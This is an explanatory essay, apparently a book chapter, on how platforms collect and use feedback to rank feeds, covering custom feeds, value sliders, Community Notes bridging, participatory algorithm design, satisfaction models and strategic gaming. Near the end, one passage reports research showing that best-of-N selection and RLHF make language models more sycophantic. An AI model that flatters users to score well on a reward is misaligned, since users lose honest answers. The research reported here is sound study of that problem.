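YouTube lets people describe a feed in a sentence. Rijo (2026) reports in *YouTube lifts custom feed limit to 3, or 8 for Premium members* that on 22 October 2026 YouTube began offering "custom feeds" to signed-in viewers in the United States who are at least 13 and use the app in English. A viewer can type a request such as "guided meditations under 10 minutes" and save the result as a separate feed at the top of the Home page. Viewers can keep three of these feeds, or eight if they pay for Premium, and a feed expires after 30 days without use. Social Media Today reports that X and Threads have also experimented with conversational requests.

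A system has to turn such a sentence into conditions it can check or compare. "Under 10 minutes" can be a strict filter, because the platform knows the length of every video. No field records whether a video is a guided meditation, but a language model can judge whether the title and description fit, or the system can represent the phrase and the videos as points in the same space and find the videos closest to the phrase. The system must then rank the matching videos. YouTube requires people to keep their watch history on, which suggests that the order still depends partly on past behaviour.

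Saving requests as separate feeds lets someone choose meditation at bedtime and football at lunch without the system averaging the two. But the app still opens to the ordinary Home feed, so a request helps only when someone remembers to tap it.

### An interview instead of an empty box

Some workshop participants hoped that language models would make controls more useful, but others doubted that people who won't tap a button would write full sentences. *Social Media Feed Elicitation* reports that people who do write something tend to leave out important details. One of its participants asked for news about "my community" without saying where that was, and a fan of American football who asked for sports got a feed full of soccer.

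The researchers asked 400 people in the United States to describe, in their own words, a feed they would like. They then randomly assigned each person to one of two ways of improving the description. One group got a written form with hints about what to cover, such as the feed's purpose and topics, how they wanted to feel, and what to avoid. For the other group, a language model asked about the same things one question at a time, adapted its questions to the answers, and had people rate each preference as mild, normal or essential.

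A language model then turned each description into a feed in two steps. It first discarded posts that were irrelevant or that the person had ruled out. It then gave each remaining post a rating from 0 to 1, and the system sorted the posts by this rating alone, without using engagement or recency. For a person who wanted unbiased news, the interview produced a scale on which a short summary of verified facts with a link to a good source would get 0.8 or more, an accurate summary without a link 0.3 to 0.5, and a rumour presented as fact 0. The researchers kept the steps separate because, in a single step, posts on a forbidden topic could still get high ratings for their other qualities.

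Participants compared two unlabeled lists: the top 20 posts from their first description and the top 20 from the improved one. The posts came from a set of up to 20,000 on Bluesky.

| | Preferred the improved feed | No preference | Preferred the feed from their first description |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| After the written form | 33% | 37% | 28% |

So the 29% who favoured the baseline preferred a feed built from their own unaided description, not a platform's ordinary feed. The study can't show whether either feed would beat one ranked by engagement. It found that an adaptive conversation helped more than a list of hints, though the difference between the groups was modest. People liked 56% of the posts in the interview feed and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the feed from their first description.

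People in the form group rated the posts from their first description higher than people in the interview group rated theirs. On the scale of the study's statistical model, this difference was 0.31, while the interview improved ratings by 0.25. By that measure, the interview group was no happier with its new feed than the form group was with its first attempt. The researchers think the interview made people more exacting because they had worked out what they wanted. That is plausible and may be a benefit, but it means a better description doesn't guarantee a more satisfied user.

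An interview can also produce too many conditions. Some participants found their new feed repetitive, and one who wanted *Star Wars* posts got fewer of them than before, probably because too few also met the participant's other wishes. A larger pool of posts would help. Participants found the interview less frustrating than the form, but they were paid $11 for a task of about 40 minutes, and ordinary users would have to do it unpaid.

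### Sliders for nineteen values

*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* describes an interface that lets people choose which values, rather than which topics, they want to see in posts. It has a slider for each of 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition, wealth and pleasure, running from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more). A language model rates how strongly each post expresses each value, from 0 to 6. The post's score is a weighted sum, like X's, but the weights are the user's slider settings.

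Suppose someone sets caring to 1 and wealth to −0.5 and leaves the rest at zero. An appeal for a food bank, rated 5 for caring, scores 5. A story about a millionaire's donation, rated 4 for caring and 4 for wealth, scores 4 − 2 = 2. A weather forecast, which expresses neither value, scores 0. A post that reads like an advertisement for a luxury watch, rated 6 for wealth, scores −3.

The language model's ratings were slightly closer to the average human rating than a typical individual's were (an average error of 0.95 points against 1.07). To test whether people could recognise a re-ranked feed, the researchers reordered posts from participants' own X feeds and showed them the new feed beside X's version, without labels. When the new feed promoted one value that the person held strongly, people picked it out 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. In a second experiment, 250 people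 set the sliders themselves. Those who moved one slider recognised their feed 73% of the time, and those who moved more than one recognised it 62% of the time.

The drop matters because a control that people can't see working is likely to go unused, like the "not interested" button. Some participants with all 19 sliders also complained of too many options, though people who were allowed only a few wanted more. The experiments tested recognition, not satisfaction, and a person might recognise a feed full of caring and tradition but still find it dull. The formula adds to this risk to some extent, because a post that expresses no values can never score above zero. The re-ranked feeds expressed all the values more strongly overall, which leaves less room for posts that express none, such as a friend's joke or a bus timetable.

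### What European law requires

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, requires platforms that use recommender systems to explain the main parameters in plain language in their terms and conditions. They must name the most important criteria and give the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several options for ordering what people see, it must let users switch between them at any time, through a function that is easy to reach from the feed itself. Small companies are generally exempt.

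Article 38 also requires very large platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, to offer, for each recommender system, at least one option that isn't based on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess things such as someone's interests or behaviour.

The law doesn't require a platform to make that option the default, to let people describe what they want, or to show that its "not interested" button works. A feed of the newest or most popular posts can meet the requirement, but may be a poor alternative for people who want better personalisation rather than none. Three of the Chinese interviewees had turned personalisation off, either for privacy or to avoid getting hooked, but all three turned it back on because the feed was much less relevant without it.

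## People and models who judge on behalf of everyone

Raters' judgements affect what other people see, whereas a "not interested" click or a typed request mainly changes the user's own feed. Some raters are paid and others volunteer. In a few projects, the people affected have also decided how much each consideration should count.

### Paid raters

Google pays people to judge its search results by published guidelines. It uses their ratings to test changes to the ranking. Raters score what the old and new versions return for the same searches, and engineers compare the scores. A low rating doesn't directly push a page down the results. In the mid-2010s, Facebook paid a panel of people to rate the posts in their own feeds and explain their ratings. Cunningham and colleagues report that Facebook has also used professional raters, who score posts on whether they inform, connect or entertain.

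The MovieLens study split a rating into parts that included a film's appeal to viewers in general and its match with the particular viewer. When panellists rate their own feeds, their ratings reflect both. A professional who rates a post meant for strangers can judge only its general quality, so the rating can help a platform promote a good post but not find the people who would want it.

Unlike ordinary users, paid raters also read attentively and follow instructions. This makes their ratings less useful for learning what people enjoy, but more useful for finding what people overlook. In 2021 and 2022, Facebook released lists of its 20 most-viewed posts and links. The Integrity Institute found that between 60% and 80% of the posts failed basic quality checks, for reasons such as an anonymous account or copied content. Users had made these posts popular, so raters who reacted exactly as users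 do would not have flagged them.

Cost limits how many posts raters can judge. If a rater earns $15 an hour and judges one post a minute, each judgement costs 25 cents, and three judgements on each of a million posts would cost $750,000. Platforms therefore often train a classifier on the raters' labels and use it to score the rest, much as they do with survey answers. The people who write the raters' guidelines then have far more influence on the ranking than any single rater.

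### How Community Notes works

In Community Notes, X's fact-checking system, volunteers write notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Until 28 February 2022, a simple majority decided which notes appeared, according to *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026). Under that rule, whichever political side had more raters could publish the notes it liked. The algorithm that replaced it selects notes that people who usually disagree find helpful, an approach called bridging.

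Laprevotte (2026), in *Needs More Ratings*, sets out the core equation, which predicts how rater *u* will rate note *n*:

predicted rating = *μ* + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ × *f*ₙ

- *μ* is the general level of ratings across the whole system.
- *i*ᵤ is the rater's generosity.
- *i*ₙ, the note's intercept, is how helpful the note seems once viewpoint is set aside.
- *f*ᵤ and *f*ₙ are the viewpoints of the rater and the note. If they have the same sign, their product raises the predicted rating, and if they have opposite signs, it lowers it.

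The system is not given the contributors' politics. Every hour, it searches for the numbers that best predict all the ratings, which come from about 1.5 million raters on three million notes. Two people who keep rating the same notes in opposite ways get viewpoint factors of opposite sign. X publishes a note only if its intercept is at least 0.40, its viewpoint factor is between −0.5 and 0.5, and it meets further conditions, such as a minimum surplus of helpful ratings.

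Take four equally generous raters, three with a viewpoint of −1 and one with a viewpoint of +1, and let *μ* be 0.2. They rate two notes:

| Rater | Viewpoint | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ben | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cleo | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| Dan | +1 | 0 | 1 |

Both notes have three helpful ratings out of four, so a majority rule would treat them alike. For note A, the equation fits the ratings exactly if

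0.2 + *i*ₙ − *f*ₙ = 1 (Ana, Ben and Cleo)

0.2 + *i*ₙ + *f*ₙ = 0 (Dan)

which gives an intercept of 0.3 and a viewpoint factor of −0.5. Note A fails both tests. For note B, the average rating is 2/3 on Ana's side and 1 on Dan's, which gives an intercept of 0.63 and a viewpoint factor of 0.17, so note B passes both. If a hundred more people with Ana's viewpoint rated note A helpful, its intercept would still be 0.3, because the equation would put their support down to viewpoint.

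The real system is stricter than this calculation, since it also penalises large numbers. The penalty on intercepts is five times the penalty on viewpoint factors (0.15 against 0.03). When support for a note could reflect either helpfulness or a shared viewpoint, the model therefore leans towards viewpoint. The penalty also makes a note wait for more ratings. Laprevotte shows that it works as if every note had about nine extra ratings that counted neither for nor against it:

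intercept = *r* × *k* / (*k* + 8.97)

Here *k* is the number of ratings, and *r* is the average amount by which they exceed what the raters' generosity and viewpoints would predict. With four ratings, note B's 0.63 shrinks to 0.20. If later ratings followed the same pattern, the note would qualify with its sixteenth rating.

As a side effect, a helpful rating can lower a note's score. For example, a generous rater with no leaning either way might usually give 0.7. If that rater marks a note helpful (1.0), the rating is only 0.3 above the model's prediction. The note needs an average of 0.40 above prediction, so this rating can push a note that had just qualified back below the threshold.

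### Fast enough, and often enough?

Volunteers can judge well. Laprevotte cites research in which small, politically balanced crowds were as accurate as professional fact-checkers, and a study in which medical professionals judged 98% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines accurate. In other studies, notes reduced resharing of misleading posts by 45 to 62%.

Speed and coverage are much worse. X publishes about 9% of proposed notes, on average 26 hours after the post. Meta, which adopted X's open-source algorithm in 2025, published 6%. Earlier research found that notes became visible after roughly 80% of a post's engagement had happened, and that 91% of posts with at least one proposed note never displayed any.

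If a note appears after 80% of a post's resharing has happened and halves the rest, it prevents about 10% of the total. If only 9% of posts with a proposed note ever display one, and these posts are typical of the rest, the reduction across all posts with a proposed note is about 1%. This fits the finding that rolling out the programme did little to reduce overall engagement with misinformation, even though each published note greatly reduced later resharing.

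Many notes fail only because they have too few ratings. Laprevotte examined 529,847 unpublished notes that met every core condition except the intercept, and found that a third would qualify if they kept receiving ratings like the ones they already had. But 44% of the older notes in this group received no further ratings from established raters after the first day. Low publication rates also discourage volunteers, since people whose first note was published were far more likely to write another.

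Laprevotte instead proposes judging a note by precedent. For raters on each side, the rule measures how strongly they support the note, how strongly they oppose it, how many there are, and how many hold views far from the centre. The rule publishes a note if it does at least as well on all eight measures as each of five notes that X has already published. It also requires a minimum of support, rejects notes that do no better than one X has turned down, and checks that an additional strongly negative rating would not change the result.

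In a replay of 857,256 notes written between November 2025 and August 2026, adding this rule to X's own would have published 39% more notes. Notes that both systems published would have appeared earlier by a median of 0.9 hours and a mean of 9.3. Contributors usually rate notes on posts that have already reached their feeds, so Laprevotte judged quality by a separate set of ratings that X collects by showing people notes at random. The added notes scored slightly lower in that set, with 85.8% of ratings "helpful", compared with 90.8% for everything X published. The replay cannot show how earlier publication would change later ratings. The rule would also make it easier for a coordinated group to get its note published.

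### Agreement along which line?

The equation represents disagreement along only one dimension. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) reports that X limits the viewpoint factor to a single number to avoid overfitting (mistaking chance patterns for real ones) and expects to add more dimensions as its data grow. A single left-right dimension may work reasonably well in the United States, but it may not in a country divided by language and religion as well as party.

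The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, raised this problem when Meta asked it which countries should not get its version of the system. In *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026), the Board warns that a misleading or harmful note about a minority could win support from majority groups on both sides of the main divide, and the algorithm would then treat their shared prejudice as consensus. The Board also found that delays and the small number of published notes raise "serious doubts" about how far the system can deal with harmful misinformation.

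Bridging also can't help with posts that nobody writes a note about. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system across languages, compares this weakness to gaps in Wikipedia, where some subjects have no article because no volunteer has chosen to write one. Two researchers told the Oversight Board that writing and rating notes is unpaid "data labor" that benefits platforms, and that journalists may do a disproportionate share of it.

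Language models have made notes easier to write. Since July 2025, X has let contributors submit notes written by their own AI systems, but people still rate them. This adds to the notes waiting for ratings, and ratings were already scarce.

### Ranking posts by agreement

A platform could use the same idea to rank posts, as well as to choose which notes appear beneath them. An internal Facebook study in 2020 found that comments were much higher quality when a politically diverse audience engaged with them than when only like-minded people did. The language was more helpful and respectful, and people engaged less with bullying. A platform can measure this kind of diverse engagement from reactions it already records, without recruiting raters.

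In June 2025, X began a pilot to find posts liked by people who typically disagree with each other, as reported in Axios' *X piloting new program to elevate content users agree on* (2025). When early likes suggested that a post had this appeal, X asked some Community Notes contributors to rate it. Social Media Today quotes X as saying that the ratings would not affect a post's reach but might help to highlight such posts in future.

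One of the five alternative feeds that Stray and colleagues tested around the 2024 US election replaced posts about political and social issues with other posts on such issues that a language model expected both the average Republican and the average Democrat to find valuable, interesting and engaging. A post's score was the lower of its two party scores, so a post with 0.9 for one party and 0.3 for the other ranked below a post with 0.6 for both, although their averages are equal. If the replacements had not been limited to political and social issues, pictures of dogs would have scored very well.

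This feed had no human raters. In Community Notes, a contributor who objects to a note can lower its score, but a Democrat who thinks the language model is wrong about what Democrats value has no comparable way to correct it.

### Letting a community set the trade-offs

Raters judge items against criteria that somebody else has chosen, but in the food-donation project mentioned at the start, the people affected chose the criteria's weights themselves. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) describes a year's work with 412 Food Rescue, a non-profit in Pittsburgh. The non-profit's dispatchers decide which pantry, shelter or other organisation gets each donation of surplus food from shops and canteens, and volunteers deliver it. Some dispatchers handled more than 100 donations on a busy day and often chose whichever recipient was convenient, so 20% of the recipients got 70% of the donations.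 Sending food to poorer areas might mean longer drives, and the staff weren't sure how to weigh need against distance.

The researchers recruited 23 participants from the staff, recipient organisations, volunteers and donors. They used earlier interviews to choose eight factors, including travel time, poverty, access to fresh food, and how long it had been since the last donation. Each participant then read descriptions of 40 to 50 pairs of possible recipients and chose which one in each pair should get the food.

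Software used these answers to learn a weight for each factor. Suppose one participant's answers imply a weight of 2 for poverty and −1 for travel time, with both factors on a scale from 0 to 1. A distant pantry in a poor area (poverty 0.8, travel time 0.9) scores 1.6 − 0.9 = 0.7, and a nearby one in a better-off area (0.3 and 0.2) scores 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4, so the model would send the food to the distant pantry. The software adjusted the weights until they best explained the answers, on the assumption that people usually, but not always, pick the recipient with the higher score.

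Fifteen participants also wrote their own scoring rules, and the researchers compared each person's rules with their learned model on 50 new questions. For the 14 people with published results, the learned models predicted 83% of the answers on average and the hand-written rules predicted 78%. Ten participants then chose the learned model to represent them, and five chose their own rules.

The same person could express different values when writing rules than when comparing recipients. One staff member favoured poverty and income in her rules, but gave more weight to travel time in the comparisons because they reminded her of her daily work. She chose the model based on the comparisons. A recipient's representative chose his own rules, although they predicted 76% of his answers and the learned model predicted 90%. He thought a policy should follow from principles, not individual cases. Clicks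 and considered answers differ in a similar way. In this study, each person could decide which version of their preferences should count.

### One vote, many rankings

When a donation arrives, the software uses each participant's model to rank every eligible recipient, then combines the rankings with a Borda vote. With *m* options, a first-place ranking earns *m* − 1 points, a second-place ranking *m* − 2, and so on down to zero. The participants also proposed how much say each group should have. On average they gave the staff 46% of the votes, recipients 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. Even the donors gave their own group the smallest share or tied it for smallest. The three staff members split their 46%, so each had about five times as much influence as each of the eight people representing recipients.

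Suppose there are three possible recipients and each group is unanimous:

| Group | Votes | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 46 | Church | Shelter | Pantry |
| Recipients | 24 | Pantry | Shelter | Church |
| Volunteers | 19 | Shelter | Pantry | Church |
| Donors | 11 | Pantry | Shelter | Church |

If only first choices counted, the church would win with 46 votes. Under the Borda rule, the church gets 46 × 2 = 92 points, the pantry gets 89 and the shelter gets 119. The shelter wins because no group puts it last, even though only the volunteers rank it first. Like the bridging algorithm, the rule favours options with broad support, but it doesn't require information about who usually disagrees with whom. The dispatcher sees the top twelve recipients, with an explanation of how each group ranked them, and makes the final decision.

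Lee and colleagues ran the system on 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with those of the dispatchers:

| Measure | Dispatchers | Collective algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Inequality between recipients (Gini index, 0 to 100) | 68 | 42 |
| Donations to the half of recipients that got least | about 5% | about 20% |
| Median poverty rate in recipients' areas | 18.3% | 21.6% |
| Median distance from donor to recipient | 6.15 miles | 5.5 miles |

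The food would have been spread more evenly and reached poorer areas, with slightly shorter drives. But participation may not explain all of these gains. Choosing recipients at random would have cut the inequality index even further, to 32, so much of the more even spread comes from no longer picking whichever organisation the dispatcher remembers. The shorter drives and the shift towards poorer areas reflect the factors that participants cared about, but a competent engineer who had never met them might have designed an algorithm with similar results, and the study didn't test one. It was also a simulation, so it couldn't show whether volunteers would have accepted the trips.

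### Did people find it fair?

All the participants said they trusted the algorithm more and saw it as fairer because the organisation cared about fairness and included several groups. Some also became more sympathetic to the staff after facing the same hard choices. The staff had assumed that volunteers cared mostly about short drives, but the volunteers' models varied widely. One staff member wondered whether she had been listening mainly to people who complained.

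The people who gave these opinions had spent hours building the system, and their interviewers were the researchers who had worked on it with them. One donor said the algorithm was fair because he had come to know and trust those researchers. That is a sensible reason for him, but it can't reassure the thousands of people who never met the researchers. Openness didn't always increase trust. One volunteer saw that the staff gave less weight to poverty and food access than she did, and she trusted the organisation less afterwards, though she still called the algorithm fair.

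The people who eat the food took no part because Lee and colleagues lacked contact details for them. Instead, the researchers relied on staff at pantries and shelters to speak for their interests. Nearly all the participants were white, and most of those who described their education had a university degree. The researchers planned to recruit more widely, but volunteers tend to be people with time to spare.

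Paying participants in the food project cost little, but the project took a lot of effort. At $10 an hour, a participant who attended all four sessions earned roughly $45. The work took a year of researchers' time, and only 15 of the 23 participants finished. Using the method for a feed would be harder, because a feed has hundreds of factors where the food project had eight, and it must produce a ranking in about a second, whereas the donation software took five. Lee and colleagues limit their method, in its current form, to decisions that don't have to be instantaneous. A platform could still use a panel to settle a few large trade-offs, such as how much predicted satisfaction should count against predicted watch time, and leave the individual predictions to its models.

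### Designing with the people affected

Ekstrand and colleagues want engineers to co-design recommenders for social good with the people these systems affect. Users who only evaluate the designers' ideas can make a bad one fail by ignoring it, but they have no way to say that the system was built for the wrong goal. Even a well-meaning team might build a recommender to save energy without learning what its users consider a fair way to save it.

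They trace participatory design to Scandinavian trade unions, which wanted workers to have a say over workplace technology. In that tradition, participation is meant to share power as well as gather better information. WeBuildAI did not meet that standard. Its participants set the weights and the voting shares, but the researchers chose the final list of factors, the learning method and the voting rule.

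*What if I Don't Like any of the Choices?* objects to any method that collects and combines individual preferences. Using the assignment of pupils to schools as its case, it argues that such methods may hold back social and distributive justice. A family can rank the schools on offer but can't use the ranking to demand that the nearest school be improved. Similarly, someone who rates posts can't use the ratings to say that the app should stop scrolling at midnight. Preferences are still useful for choosing among existing options, but people need discussion or some other way to add new ones.

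Co-design also has to handle conflict between the groups that take part. Creators may want exposure for new work while users want familiar favourites, and the people a news story describes may not want to see it or have it spread. Someone must decide which of these groups to include and how much each counts. At 412 Food Rescue, the participants largely agreed on the goals but disagreed about how to balance them. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested their method on a polarised community, which a large social network would involve.

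### When a model does the rating

A language model can rate millions of items for far less than human raters would cost. In the experiment with sliders for nineteen values, the model's ratings of posts came slightly closer to the average human rating than a typical individual's did. That makes a model a reasonable substitute for a paid rater who applies written criteria. Predicting whether a particular person was satisfied is harder.

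Researchers at Renmin University of China and the search company Baidu ran this harder test on AI-written search summaries. *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* uses 6,589 searches after which people rated the summary from 1 to 5. The researchers trained their model on about 80% of these searches and tested all the methods on the rest:

| Method | Correlation with users' ratings | Average error (points) |
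|---|---|---|
| Automatic check that the summary's sources support it | 0.03 | 1.87 |
| Language model that sees the search and the summary | 0.35 | 1.36 |
| Conventional model that also uses behaviour | 0.41 | 1.26 |
| Language model trained to interpret behaviour | 0.46 | 1.08 |

The best model's predictions account for about 21% (0.46²) of the variation in users' ratings. The model would be useful for comparing two versions of a summary over thousands of searches, but its average error of more than a point on a five-point scale makes it a poor predictor of any one person's experience. The ratings also came from a pop-up questionnaire, so we can't tell from this test how well the model predicts the opinions of people who ignore such questions.

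Behaviour helped because the text of a summary can't show what the reader needed. The trained model interprets an ambiguous action, such as a long stay on a web page, using the search, the summary and the page. In a separate test with an untrained language model, removing the information about behaviour lowered the correlation from 0.41 to 0.35.

The first row of the table shows almost no relation between how satisfied people were with a summary and whether its sources supported it, at least as the automatic check measured support. Most readers don't look up the sources, so they may be satisfied with a false answer. A search company that replaced its quality raters with a satisfaction model would lose the people whose job is to catch such answers.

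### What is left of participation

Models also stood in for people at 412 Food Rescue, so people didn't have to vote on each donation themselves. But each model represented the particular person who had trained it, and 15 of the participants had also seen where their model disagreed with them and chosen it over an alternative. With a satisfaction model trained on everyone's answers, people still supply the examples, but nobody sees or approves the predictions the system makes on their behalf. When a company prompts a language model to predict what users would think, as Stray and colleagues did for the two parties, users don't even supply examples, and the result depends on what the model learned from its training text.

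A model's judgments also can't reflect knowledge that nobody has given it. A staff member at the food charity valued having a person make the final choice because a computer would never know that somebody at a certain organisation loves peaches and makes peach pies. Hayek's argument about dispersed knowledge is about facts like this. A model can replace many repeated answers to a familiar question, but people still have to report what has changed and what the question left out.

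The search study suggests using predicted satisfaction as the reward for training the systems that write the summaries. Every new summary would then be written to get a high score from the model, and the company would need fresh ratings from real users to find out whether the summaries still satisfied them.

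## Strategic answers, over-optimised predictions and manipulated users

Once feedback changes what a platform shows, people have a reason to use it to influence the results, as well as to say what they think. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2019 study of Twitter users who reported tweets and dismissed posts to benefit themselves, their accounts or a cause. Platform staff at their workshop said that people often use controls strategically to change what others see.

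### Reports aimed at other people

Honest reports are rare, so a small organised group can easily outnumber them. If 20 ordinary viewers and 200 members of a campaign each report a post, 91% of the reports come from the campaign.

Some platforms cap or normalise these signals. They can normalise them, for example, by dividing each report by the number of reports that account files in a month. If the campaigners file 50 reports each in a month and the ordinary viewers file one each, the campaign's 200 reports count for 200/50 = 4 and the viewers' 20 reports count for 20. A cap is cruder because it ignores an account's reports beyond some limit.

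Platforms have also explored trust scores for individual users. A score can determine whether a user's report immediately lowers a post's ranking or sends the post to a human reviewer, and it can help identify "brigaders", people who coordinate to push content up or down. LinkedIn uses reports to decide what its reviewers look at first. A false report in such a design wastes a reviewer's time but doesn't lower the post's ranking.

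These defences can also hurt honest users. A person who faces daily harassment may have good reason to file 50 reports a month, and normalising would count each one as a fiftieth of a report. New accounts have no record, so a platform has to either trust the fake ones or discount genuine newcomers. Cunningham and colleagues give no figures on how well caps or trust scores work.

Using a related method, Facebook found that it could identify low-quality content from negative reactions by a diverse set of people, added up for each account that posts. The method moved survey measures such as "is this high quality" by more than 2%. This signal would be harder to fake because, as in Community Notes, a campaign would have to recruit people who don't usually agree with it.

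### Listening for the algorithm's benefit

Random surveys stop a group from arranging to be asked about an opponent's post, but an individual can still answer strategically. Someone who enjoyed a true-crime video may tap "Dissatisfied" to avoid getting ten more. The interviews with users of Chinese apps suggested that people adjust their behaviour to influence what they are shown, and Shirali's model explained why this can benefit them.

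In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) tested whether people use a recommender differently depending on what they think it learns from. They built a music player and analysed how 657 people used it in two five-minute sessions. Before the second session, they told one group that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave a third no such information. The player actually chose songs at random in both sessions, so the algorithm could not have caused any difference between the groups.

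People who thought likes mattered rated 11.7 songs on average, compared with 6.4 for people who thought listening time mattered. The researchers had also told half of the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end. This half rated 3.6 more songs than the others, skipped 3.0 more songs within five seconds and spent less time on each song. They seem to have given up some listening to teach the algorithm faster.

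Participants may partly have done what they thought the researchers wanted, but that can't explain everything, because the group told about listening time rated fewer songs than the group told nothing, even though its instructions never mentioned ratings. Two short sessions can't show how long people would keep acting strategically. In a survey afterwards, nearly half said they do this on real platforms, and some said they ignore things they like to avoid getting too much of them.

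A platform that announced a bigger role for likes could therefore see likes rise sharply without anyone enjoying the music more, and a satisfaction model trained on the old likes would be inaccurate on the new ones. Trust scores wouldn't help, because these users aren't trying to harm anyone. A better remedy is to ask separately whether people enjoyed something and whether they want more of it, so they don't have to misreport their enjoyment to influence what they're recommended.

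### Truthful, noisy or easy to fake

Creators also respond to the score. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, expect them to behave more strategically than users. When Facebook introduced emoji reactions, it gave each one five times the weight of a like. Leaked documents linked the high weight on "angry" to more misinformation and toxicity. In other leaked research, European political parties said a change to the algorithm had forced them to make their posts more negative.

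Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, ask how a platform should set its weights when signals differ in three ways:

- Value-faithfulness is how much more often people take an action on the better of two items, where "better" means what the user would value on reflection.
- Variance is the noise in the platform's predictions of that action, which tends to be larger when there is less data.
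- Strategy-robustness is how much it costs a creator to produce the action artificially, for instance with a clickbait title.

In their model, two creators compete for the top place in one user's feed. If neither games the system, the weights that most often put the better item first are proportional to

value-faithfulness / variance

Suppose likes have a faithfulness of 0.4 and a variance of 0.2, which gives 2. Survey answers are more faithful, at 0.6, but there are so few of them that their predictions have a variance of 0.6, which gives 1. Likes should then get twice the weight of survey answers, even though the answers say more about value. The model also gives the chance that the better item comes first:

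| Weighting | Likes : survey answers | Better item ranks first |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers only | 0 : 1 | 71% |
| Likes only | 1 : 0 | 74% |
| By faithfulness | 2 : 3 | 77% |
| By faithfulness and variance | 2 : 1 | 80% |

The weight needs to be smaller here because noise makes the predictions vary too widely. In the example of the two clips, a weak satisfaction model needed a larger weight because its predictions all lay close to the average. A platform needs to know which problem it has before it changes the weight.

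When two creators can game the signals, each puts effort into faking an action in proportion to the action's weight divided by the difficulty of faking it. Doubling the difficulty halves the effort if the weights stay the same. Because both creators face the same difficulty, they make the same effort, so neither gains on the other and the best weights for the user don't change. Only the creators lose, because their effort is wasted. A platform that cares about creators should therefore give more weight to actions that are hard to fake.

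The result that gaming doesn't harm users depends on the two creators having equal costs. If a spam network can fake likes at a lower cost than an honest creator can, it would gain from doing so. The model also leaves out users who report their opponents, so it doesn't cover brigading.

Milli and colleagues tested the formula on data covering about 70 million links shared on Facebook. They treated a "love" reaction as the measure of value, calculated weights from one month of 2017 and used them to rank the next month's links. The weights that accounted for noise produced more value than Facebook's own weights or weights based on faithfulness alone. They also put less misinformation and better sources at the top, which is stronger evidence because the formula wasn't designed to do this. But nobody saw these rankings, so the test couldn't show how users or creators would have reacted.

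### The best of a thousand

Even if everyone answers honestly, a platform can rely too heavily on its predictions. One platform's satisfaction predictions typically had a correlation of only about 0.2 with people's answers. Suppose predictions and true satisfaction both follow a bell curve with that correlation, and the system picks the highest-scoring of 1,000 items.

The highest of 1,000 values drawn from a bell curve lies about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean on average. The item's expected true satisfaction is much lower:

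0.2 × 3.24 ≈ 0.65 standard deviations

The pick is still better than a random item, which would average zero, but far worse than the most satisfying of the thousand, which would average 3.2. On average, only 4% (0.2²) of the pick's lead in the predictions comes from satisfaction and the other 96% comes from error, so the system mostly picks the item it has most overrated.

With errors of this kind, stronger selection still helps a little. The best-scoring of a million items would have a predicted satisfaction of about 4.9 and a true satisfaction of about 0.97. If the system scales its predictions down to match their accuracy, its prediction for that item will also be about 0.97.

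### Rare errors rise to the top

Real errors need not follow a bell curve. Suppose one item in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the satisfaction model, perhaps a video that imitates the style of popular tutorials but teaches nothing. The model scores these items 6 standard deviations above average, while their true satisfaction is 1 below. Across all items, the correlation between prediction and satisfaction falls only from 0.20 to 0.19, so an ordinary accuracy test would barely register the flaw. Its effect on the top pick depends on how many items the system chooses from:

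| Items to choose from | Satisfaction without the flaw | Chance that a flawed item is among them | Satisfaction with the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.31 | 1% | 0.29 |
| 100 | 0.50 | 10% | 0.36 |
| 1,000 | 0.65 | 63% | −0.39 |
| 10,000 | 0.77 | nearly 100% | −1.00 |

Choosing from more items improves the result up to a point, then worsens it, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a flawed item, and that item always ranks first. Creators would speed up the decline by copying whatever scores well.

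Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, prove a general version of this for language models. Suppose a system generates *N* answers and returns the one with the highest predicted reward. Compared with returning an answer at random, a given behaviour, such as flattery, becomes more common by

*N* × covariance(behaviour, *U*ᴺ⁻¹)

where *U* is the share of possible answers that score no higher than this one. With *N* = 2, an answer at the 90th percentile has a *U*ᴺ⁻¹ of 0.9. With *N* = 100, the figure for that answer falls to 0.00003, while an answer at the 99.9th percentile still gets 0.91. Strong selection therefore depends almost entirely on what is common among the very highest scores, and the model's accuracy on ordinary answers hardly matters. Shapira and colleagues also show that, in a related training method, a few rare answers with extreme scores can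 reverse the direction of the effect.

A cap on predictions is the simplest remedy. If the system treated every prediction above 2 as equal and chose among those items at random, only about 4% of the top picks from the pool of 1,000 would be flawed. Average satisfaction would be 0.41 instead of −0.39. If there were no flaw, the cap would lower average satisfaction from 0.65 to 0.47. Meta's fixed boost for its "likely to return" predictions is a cap of this kind.

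The platform also needs fresh surveys about what it shows now. Answers collected under an old ranking may cover few flawed items, because that ranking seldom showed them. Once a new ranking puts those items first, random surveys will pick up the complaints, and the platform can retrain the model on them. The platform can also keep a holdout group on the old ranking. If the model predicts that the new ranking will raise satisfaction, but the holdout group turns out to be happier than people who see the new ranking, the model is wrong about the items it now favours.

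### "Sending Love"

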